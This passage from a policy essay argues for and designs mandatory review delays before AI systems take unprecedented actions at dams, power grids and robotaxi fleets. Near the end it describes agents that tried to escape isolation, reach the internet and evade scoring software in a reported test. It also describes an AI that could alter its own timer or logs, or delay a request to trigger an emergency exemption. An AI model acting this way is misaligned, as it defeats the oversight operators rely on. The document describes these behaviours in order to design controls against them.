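Real requests also come in bursts. One person can easily handle twenty false holds a day, less than one an hour, if they are spread out. But a storm makes many situations unfamiliar at once, much as the San Francisco power cut did for Waymo's cars. If 20 requests arrive in an hour, the reviewer will finish about 10 and have 10 left. Even if the rate then drops to 4 an hour, clearing the backlog will take about another 100 minutes. Reviewers should therefore start with the request that has the least time left, and skip any whose time budget has already run out.

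### Giving the AI an attention budget

A designer can also make an AI treat people's attention as scarce. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes work by Marot and colleagues on an assistant for power grid operators. The assistant raises an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions, so that a person has time to understand the problem before taking over.

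Marot and colleagues, whose project is led by France's grid operator, built operators' limited attention into a competition in which AI agents ran a simulated grid. Each alarm used up part of an attention budget that refilled slowly, so an agent that raised alarms constantly would have none left when it needed one. An agent that failed to keep the grid running scored better if it had raised an alarm early enough for an operator to respond and had identified the right part of the grid.

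Suppose the AI at the dam can interrupt the operator three times in a night. At ten in the evening, it is slightly unsure about a small change to a pump. Heavy rain is forecast, so it should probably leave the pump as it is and save the interruption for a decision about the gate. A fixed confidence threshold would not account for the forecast and could use up all three interruptions before midnight.

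Under a budget, the AI decides what to ask a reviewer about, and it may not ask when it is confident but wrong. Actions that a separate test flags as unprecedented should therefore go to a reviewer without counting against the budget. The budget could also run out in a long emergency. If it does, the AI should be limited to pre-authorised actions, and the system should call in another person.

Reviewers may also do better with several options than with one recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator. It gives operators evidence for and against a range of actions, which is meant to reduce both blind acceptance and blanket rejection. At the dam, reviewers could see openings of 55, 60 and 70 per cent, with the predicted reservoir and river levels for each.

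### Checking by machine

Software can do some reviews in seconds. A power-flow simulation calculates the current in every line and the voltage at every substation after a proposed change, so it can show that disconnecting one line would overload another. A hydraulic simulation calculates water levels and pressures in the same way. A person might need an hour to do these calculations for a single action, while the software can repeat them for every new request during a storm.

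A simulation checks only what its model includes. A standard power-flow calculation finds the state the grid settles into, so it doesn't show oscillations on the way there or generators that disconnect at the wrong voltage. Both contributed to the Iberian blackout. A simulator may also be wrong about an action that nobody has tried, as explained earlier.

It can also fail simply because the data are wrong. On the day of the 2003 blackout in North America, the regional coordinator for the Midwest had software that estimated the state of the grid and tested what would happen if more equipment failed. The blackout task force found that the software could not get a good solution for much of the afternoon, partly because it lacked the correct status of lines that were out of service. It was fully working again about two minutes before the failure began to spread across the region.

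A second AI model can check things that a simulation can't, such as whether the first AI misread an operating rule, confused feet with metres or overlooked a note about a crew in the riverbed. But it may miss the same things as the first AI, and it may rely on the same faulty gauge. If that gauge reads a metre too low, the simulation will also start from the wrong water level, so the action can pass both checks without anyone testing the gauge.

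Reviewers can easily catch some of these errors by comparing measurements. At the invented dam, the measured flows mean the water should be rising 36 centimetres an hour. If the gauge hasn't moved for an hour, at least one of the readings is wrong. A camera pointed at a painted scale on the dam wall would measure the water level independently of the gauge.

A second model could also help the human reviewer by generating arguments against the proposed action. Srinivasan and Thomason found that showing participants reasons the AI might be wrong when their trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Showing such reasons every time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. The second model should therefore generate counterarguments only for actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

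### When human review makes results worse

If an AI is right more often than its reviewers, letting them overrule it can increase the number of mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues noted that people working with an AI typically do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The AI in their experiment was wrong a quarter of the time. Current models are far more accurate at many tasks, so a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that they could wrongly overrule.

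*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested how concern for one's image affects the use of AI. Participants knew that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, but those in the treatment group followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25 per cent of the time, so they did worse. An operator who worries about looking like a rubber stamp might also reject good actions to seem independent. Utilities should therefore not judge reviewers by how often they reject actions.

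This is a good argument against human review of routine actions, but a deliberation delay does not apply to those. The argument is weaker for unprecedented actions, because an AI's record consists almost entirely of routine ones. If 1 action in 10,000 is unprecedented, getting every one of those wrong would lower the AI's overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. An accuracy of 99.9 per cent over two years is therefore almost no evidence that the AI will be right the first time it opens the gate past 50 per cent.

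The reviewer has no record with such actions either, and may be worse at them than the AI. Reviewers are most likely to help when they know or can find out something the AI can't, such as whether a sensor has been faulty all week or whether anglers are on the riverbank. A reviewer who spends the time redoing the AI's calculations will probably do them less well than the simulator. A reviewer who phones the campsite downstream may learn in two minutes whether it is full or empty. If it is empty and nothing else needs checking, the gate can start to open without waiting for the remaining 28 minutes.

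## Whether the law should require a delay

Utilities can set up delays and reviews without a legal requirement. As of December 2026, the main European and North American rules on AI in infrastructure deal with stopping an AI, overruling it or managing its risks. None of the rules described below requires an AI to wait before it acts.

### What the rules require now

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components used to run road traffic, digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. AI already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private water company that installs an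 AI in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the duties.

Under the amended Act, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used solely for other purposes, such as optimisation or convenience, counts only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published two months before the amendment, are narrower. They cover AI only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and is used by an operator that a member state has designated as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same AI would be outside the rules at a company without that designation. The draft classifies AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk,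 but not AI that forecasts electricity demand. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, but authorities will probably use them as a benchmark.

The supplier of a plant like Hwaseong could describe an AI that sets chemical doses as an optimiser, which the draft would exclude. But a wrong dose could make people ill, so the amended Act should cover the AI. The dam in the earlier examples is a less clear case. It could qualify if it supplied drinking water or generated electricity, but the draft's list of water services does not mention flood control.

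For systems that qualify, the Act's article on human oversight (European Commission consolidated text) requires a design that lets people monitor, override and stop the AI. Stopping it must bring the system "to a halt in a safe state", but a dam in a flood may have no such state. Although the article sets no waiting period, it requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a technical standard could perhaps call for a delay on certain actions without a new law.

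A stop button also depends on someone deciding to press it, and a veto window has the same weakness. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later.

Perez surveyed forty AI rules and policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements for stopping an AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart. The US Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI, though a member introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

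The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) specifically addresses AI that controls critical infrastructure, but it only requires the operator to write a reasonable risk-management policy, and not until the AI is deployed. This duty applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define. The original bill would also have required operators to have a way to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and a tested plan for running the plant without it. Legislators removed both requirements.

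The same Act could make a state deliberation delay harder to defend. It requires state and local restrictions on private computing that infringe rights to property and free expression to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that this standard, called strict scrutiny, is very difficult for a government to satisfy. A half-hour wait before every AI action at every plant would probably fail it, while a wait before only a few dangerous actions would have a better chance.

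North American grid standards set deadlines for acting and require authorisation for changes to control systems, but set no minimum wait. One of them, CIP-004, covers background checks and training for people with electronic access to those systems. An article on Energy Central, a power industry website, objects to suggestions that AI agents should be allowed the same access.

After the December 2025 power cut, California was concerned that Waymo's cars had waited too long, so requiring a minimum wait would have made little sense. AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, sets a maximum instead. Since July 2026, it has required driverless-car companies to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official emergency message.

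The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies comes closest to a deliberation delay, because it advises operators to limit AI's active control without a person in the loop. But it is voluntary and sets no waiting period. It also warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause needless downtime, problems that a badly designed delay would make worse.

### The argument for a mandate

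A mandatory wait for deliberation needs a different justification from approach locking or a yellow light. The argument has five premises:

1. Some unprecedented actions do serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. Operators do not bear all of that harm, so they wait too little when the choice is theirs.
3. People or software can recognise such actions in advance.
4. Waiting provides information that improves the decision.
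5. A law can exempt emergencies without letting operators avoid the rule altogether.

Irreversible harm is clearly possible, since a large release from a dam could drown people, but it's much less clear how often an AI would choose such an action. None of the disasters described earlier began with an AI at a utility trying something new. People made the changes that brought down Rogers's network and crashed Windows computers, and the Cruise car was following a standard response to a side impact.

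Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about 80 per cent nobody stopped the system. In the cases of physical harm where someone could have stopped it under different arrangements, they mostly lacked the technical means. The incidents all involved harm, so they can't show how often AI causes it, but they suggest that operators should have a working way to hold or stop an AI before they need one.

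A delay can also be worthwhile when harmful actions are rare, if there is plenty of time to act. In the earlier cost model, if good actions stay useful for ten hours on average, a half-hour review that catches 60 per cent of harmful actions is worthwhile when more than about 1.6 per cent of the AI's actions are harmful. If good actions stay useful for only an hour on average, the threshold rises to about 12 per cent. A legislator who doesn't know how often the AI will be wrong should therefore start by requiring delays for decisions that aren't urgent.

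The premise about operators' incentives is weaker than it looks. In the same model, with 5 per cent of choices harmful, the longest worthwhile delay was about 10 minutes when good actions stayed useful for an hour on average. The operator may see different costs:

| Share of the harm from wrong actions that the operator pays | Share of the loss from late actions that the operator pays | Longest delay worthwhile for the operator |
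|---|---|---|
| All | All | 10 minutes |
| A fifth | All | 2 minutes |
| A fifth | A fifth | 10 minutes |
| All | A fifth | 94 minutes |

Only the second row supports a mandatory minimum. In the last row, the operator already waits far too long. Ohio in 2003 may have been closer to the last row, because cutting off customers in Cleveland would have brought the utility immediate complaints, while most of the people who later lost power lived elsewhere. A dam's owner may face similar incentives if people blame the owner for a release but blame the storm for a flood. Before setting a minimum wait, a regulator should find out which losses operators in that sector do not bear themselves.

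Identifying in advance which actions to delay is difficult for both lawyers and software. Montana left "consequential decision" undefined. The European Commission's draft classifies software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk in one example, but not in another where an operator checks the results. A novelty detector alone would do no better, because most of its holds would be false alarms.

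A list of physical effects would be clearer than either. It might include "any gate opening above 50 per cent" or "any switching that cuts off more than 10,000 customers". An inspector could check both against the command log. The list would also reduce the detector's false alarms to a tolerable level, provided each hold is short.

Waiting provides information only if someone uses the time to check something. The law should therefore specify the check, such as looking at the riverbed camera or running a simulation, and let the action proceed once it is finished.

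An inspector would also need to know whether the check works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for the EU's oversight duty, from simple checklists to costly experiments. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the timer exists and that reviewers were trained, or run an experiment to measure how many bad test requests the reviewers catch. Small water companies could share the cost of these experiments.

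The premise about emergencies is the hardest to satisfy, because unprecedented actions are most useful in emergencies. A broad emergency exemption would remove the delay in most of the cases that matter, and operators could relabel ordinary actions to qualify. If the exemption is narrow, the delay would still apply in some emergencies and could cause a disaster. The exemption therefore needs a trigger that operators and the AI can't choose for themselves, such as the time left to act.

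### Alternatives to a mandatory delay

The Energy Central article argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the main power grid, though utilities could still use AI for other work. Its reason is that nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it, because the same fault may return in a slightly different form.

This is a serious argument, and a ban would be much easier to enforce than a novelty test. Nobody can definitively audit a human operator either, but a fault in a widely used model could appear at hundreds of sites on the same day, while one operator's mistake would not. A delay would give people a chance to catch each bad action that resulted from such a fault, but it would not remove the fault itself.

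However, a ban in effect requires human approval for every action, with all the drawbacks of waiting described earlier. The case for a ban is strongest where conventional automation can do the job, as with Spain's reactors, and weaker where a decision depends on hundreds of measurements and must be made within minutes. A ban also leaves people relying on AI recommendations that they may approve without checking.

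Other people want AI to act quickly, with a mathematical guarantee that each action is safe. This requires a model of the plant, a precise statement of what must never happen, and software that proves each command safe before the equipment carries it out.

In the earlier dam example, the river rises 2 centimetres for every extra 10 cubic metres a second released, and the levee overflows once the river has risen 30 centimetres. Any extra release below 150 cubic metres a second would therefore keep the river below the top of the levee. Each percentage point of gate opening releases 10 cubic metres a second, so the software could allow any opening below 65 per cent and block the AI's choice of 70 without a delay.

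The proof holds only if the model of the river is accurate. If another tributary has already raised the water by 10 centimetres, an opening of 64 per cent will cause a flood. The 2-centimetre figure also comes from a simulator, and nobody has tried such a large release. A guarantee is therefore least reliable for unprecedented actions, but still useful for fast decisions in well-understood equipment. An operator could use a proof as part of the evidence for approving an action in advance, once engineers have tested the model against measurements.

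A third group would let operators choose their own safeguards and make them pay for any harm. One advantage is that the engineers at a dam know its river better than a legislator does. They might choose a three-minute check in summer and small steps in flood season.

Liability works less well for very large harms. A company worth $200 million that causes a $2 billion flood can pay for only a tenth of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the flood. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers inspected the plant. If a city owns the water company, its residents may pay for the damage themselves through higher bills.

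The law could instead set a performance standard, which specifies the result and leaves the method to the operator. But disasters are too rare to show whether an operator meets such a standard. A dam with a 1 in 50 chance of a disaster each year has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one. The regulator could measure the review process instead, for example by requiring reviewers to catch a set share of test requests and to answer nearly all requests in time to act. Each operator could then choose the length of its delays, which is probably better than having the law fix a number of minutes.

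### A rule that could work

A workable law would require each operator to list the actions that could kill people or cut off an essential service to many customers. The regulator would approve the list, and any command outside the range of past operation would join it automatically. The AI could take all other actions without a delay. For a listed action, the rule would depend on the situation:

| Situation | What the AI may do |
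|---|---|
| The operator has approved the action in advance, and the stated conditions hold | Act at once |
| The operator has not approved it, and even a small first step could do serious, irreversible harm | Wait until someone has made the required check |
| The operator has not approved it, and a small first step is safe | Act in steps, with a check after each |
| There is no longer time for the quickest useful check | Act under the emergency exemption, after an automatic check |

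An action that operators can't split into smaller steps, such as closing a breaker, counts as one large step. A hold ends as soon as the check is finished.

The operator also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a request. At the dam, the requested action should eventually go ahead, because water over the crest could destroy the dam. A robotaxi that has hit someone should normally stay where it is. The regulator should approve these defaults along with the list, since they determine the outcome whenever nobody answers.

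The timer has to run on a separate computer between the AI and the equipment. That computer would hold the commands, calculate the time budget from the plant's instruments and keep the log, and the AI would have no access to its settings. An agent that controlled its own timer could shorten the wait or change the log, and AI agents have already tried to get around controls. In an OpenAI test in July 2026 that Perez describes, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, reached the open internet and tried to evade the software that was scoring them.

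Operators need a way to move the equipment without going through the computer that enforces the delay, because that computer can fail too. If it crashed and the timer held every command, operators would still need to be able to open a gate by hand.

### When the emergency exemption applies

The exemption should start when the time budget becomes shorter than the quickest useful check. In the earlier case, the inflow at the dam rises to 900 cubic metres a second at half past two, while the AI's request is still on hold. The water is then 72 centimetres below the crest and rising 72 centimetres an hour. Opening the gate to 90 per cent, which is enough to match the inflow, takes 30 minutes, and the water will rise another 18 centimetres in that time. The gate must therefore start moving by a quarter past three.

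If the on-call engineer needs 20 minutes to log in and 5 to check the riverbed, they must start by ten to three. If the engineer has not responded by then, the AI may sound the siren and open the gate. The water would peak about 30 centimetres below the crest. Nobody has to declare an emergency, and an inspector can repeat the calculation afterwards from the instrument records.

Two independent instruments should agree before the exemption starts, so that one broken gauge can't lift the delay. If they disagree, the system should alert an operator immediately and treat the more dangerous reading as possible when it calculates how long the operator has to respond. The exemption should lift only the delay, and the fixed limits on the equipment and the requirement to warn people downstream should stay in force.

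An AI could also trigger the exemption by asking late. If it noticed at two o'clock that a larger opening was needed but did not request it until ten to three, it would avoid the review. It might do this without intending to deceive, for instance if training had rewarded it for fast execution. Reviewers should therefore compare the time of each request with the earliest time the AI had enough information to make it.

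EU law already has a procedure for acting first and getting permission afterwards. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect generally have to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours of starting. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use.

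A utility could have the same 48 hours to report an exempt action to its regulator. The remedy would be weaker, because the regulator couldn't undo a flood. It could still correct the exemption's trigger, remove the AI's permission to take that action, or make the operator hire more night staff if the AI kept acting under the exemption because nobody answered.

### Testing the rule

On the original night at the dam, with inflow steady at 700 cubic metres a second, the rule leaves enough time. Even a small release could sweep away a person in the riverbed, so the gate stays at 50 per cent until someone checks whether anyone is there. If the engineer looks at the camera at twenty past two and sees nobody, the AI can begin the three-step opening described earlier. By the time the gate reaches 70 per cent, the reservoir has risen about 43 centimetres, a little under half of its 90-centimetre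 margin.

If nobody answers, the operator's default could be to sound the siren and start the three steps at ten past three, halfway through the time budget. The reservoir would then rise about 73 centimetres and stop 17 centimetres below the crest. That is a thin margin in a storm, so this operator might choose an earlier time.

The rule would have had mixed results in the real emergencies:

| Case | What the rule would have done | Would it have helped? |
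|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | Let reactors switch at once at voltages approved in advance | Probably, though it might not have prevented the blackout |
| Ohio, 2003 | Let an AI cut off customers in approved blocks when lines overloaded | Yes, if its measurements did not depend on the failed alarm system |
| Waymo, 2025 | Treated each crossing as routine | No, unless the list covered the fleet as a whole |
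| Cruise, 2023 | Kept the car still until someone checked underneath it | Yes, if the list covered every collision with a person |

The Waymo case shows that the list also needs entries for many machines doing the same thing at once, such as "more than 20 cars waiting for help in one district". These entries should trigger extra staffing, because a further delay would only add to the queue.

These results are also only weak evidence for the rule, because it is easy to design a rule that handles disasters whose causes are already known. A fairer test would be to install the timer at several plants for a year, set to record holds without enforcing them. With the list and detector in the earlier example, one plant would record about 180 holds in a year, about 33 of them for unprecedented actions. Ten plants would record about 330 unprecedented actions, and if 5 per cent were harmful, there would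 be about 16 harmful actions to study.

Before making any holds compulsory, a legislature could require a trial in which timers only record and do not hold actions. The trial would be too small to estimate the harm precisely, but it would show how often the time budget was too short, whether anyone was available to answer, and how many good actions the rule would have made late. The plants should keep their existing safeguards during the trial, because the timers will not stop a bad action.

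### Who answers for harm caused by waiting

Suppose the AI at the dam correctly sends a request to open the gate, but the law requires a delay and the reservoir floods a town before the delay ends. Under ordinary US negligence law, a court would be unlikely to hold the operator liable for waiting as the statute required. Governments are often immune from claims over their policy choices. The people whose homes flooded could therefore be unable to recover damages from anyone.

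A required delay might also conflict with the operator's other duties. *TOP 001 AB 6*, a reliability standard from Alberta's grid operator, AESO, that takes effect in January 2028, requires each operator of a transmission facility to "act to maintain the reliability" of its area. If a deliberation delay stopped a utility from acting while lines overloaded, the utility might have to break one rule to obey the other. A law that requires a delay has to state which duty comes first.

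The simplest solution is to let a qualified operator on duty end any delay, much as US nuclear operators may depart from their licence when public safety immediately requires it. The law would then restrict only the AI. If the operator chose to keep waiting, a court could decide whether that was reasonable given what the operator knew.

Responsibility for the remaining cases should depend on why the wait did harm. If nobody answered because the company had one person on duty for three plants, the company should pay, because it chose the staffing. If the timer overestimated how long was left, its supplier may be at fault. If everyone did their job and the required wait still caused a flood, a public fund should compensate the victims. Operators could fund it through a levy, so that the regulator can see what its rule costs.

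Reviewers should not be personally liable for honest mistakes in either direction. A reviewer who could lose their house for approving a bad release, but would face no penalty for letting a good one expire, would have a strong reason to wait. Penalties for companies should be balanced too. If courts punished harmful actions much more heavily than harmful delays, operators would be willing to wait 94 minutes when they should wait at most 10, as in the last row of the earlier table.

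A fair decision also requires evidence about an action that happened late or never happened, so the timer's log should keep the AI's original request, the predicted water levels with and without the action, each estimate of the time left, and what the reviewer saw. Perez recommends that supervising authorities and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide when to stop an AI. They would need the same access to the timer's log, because the operator and the AI's supplier would both have reasons to blame the delay.
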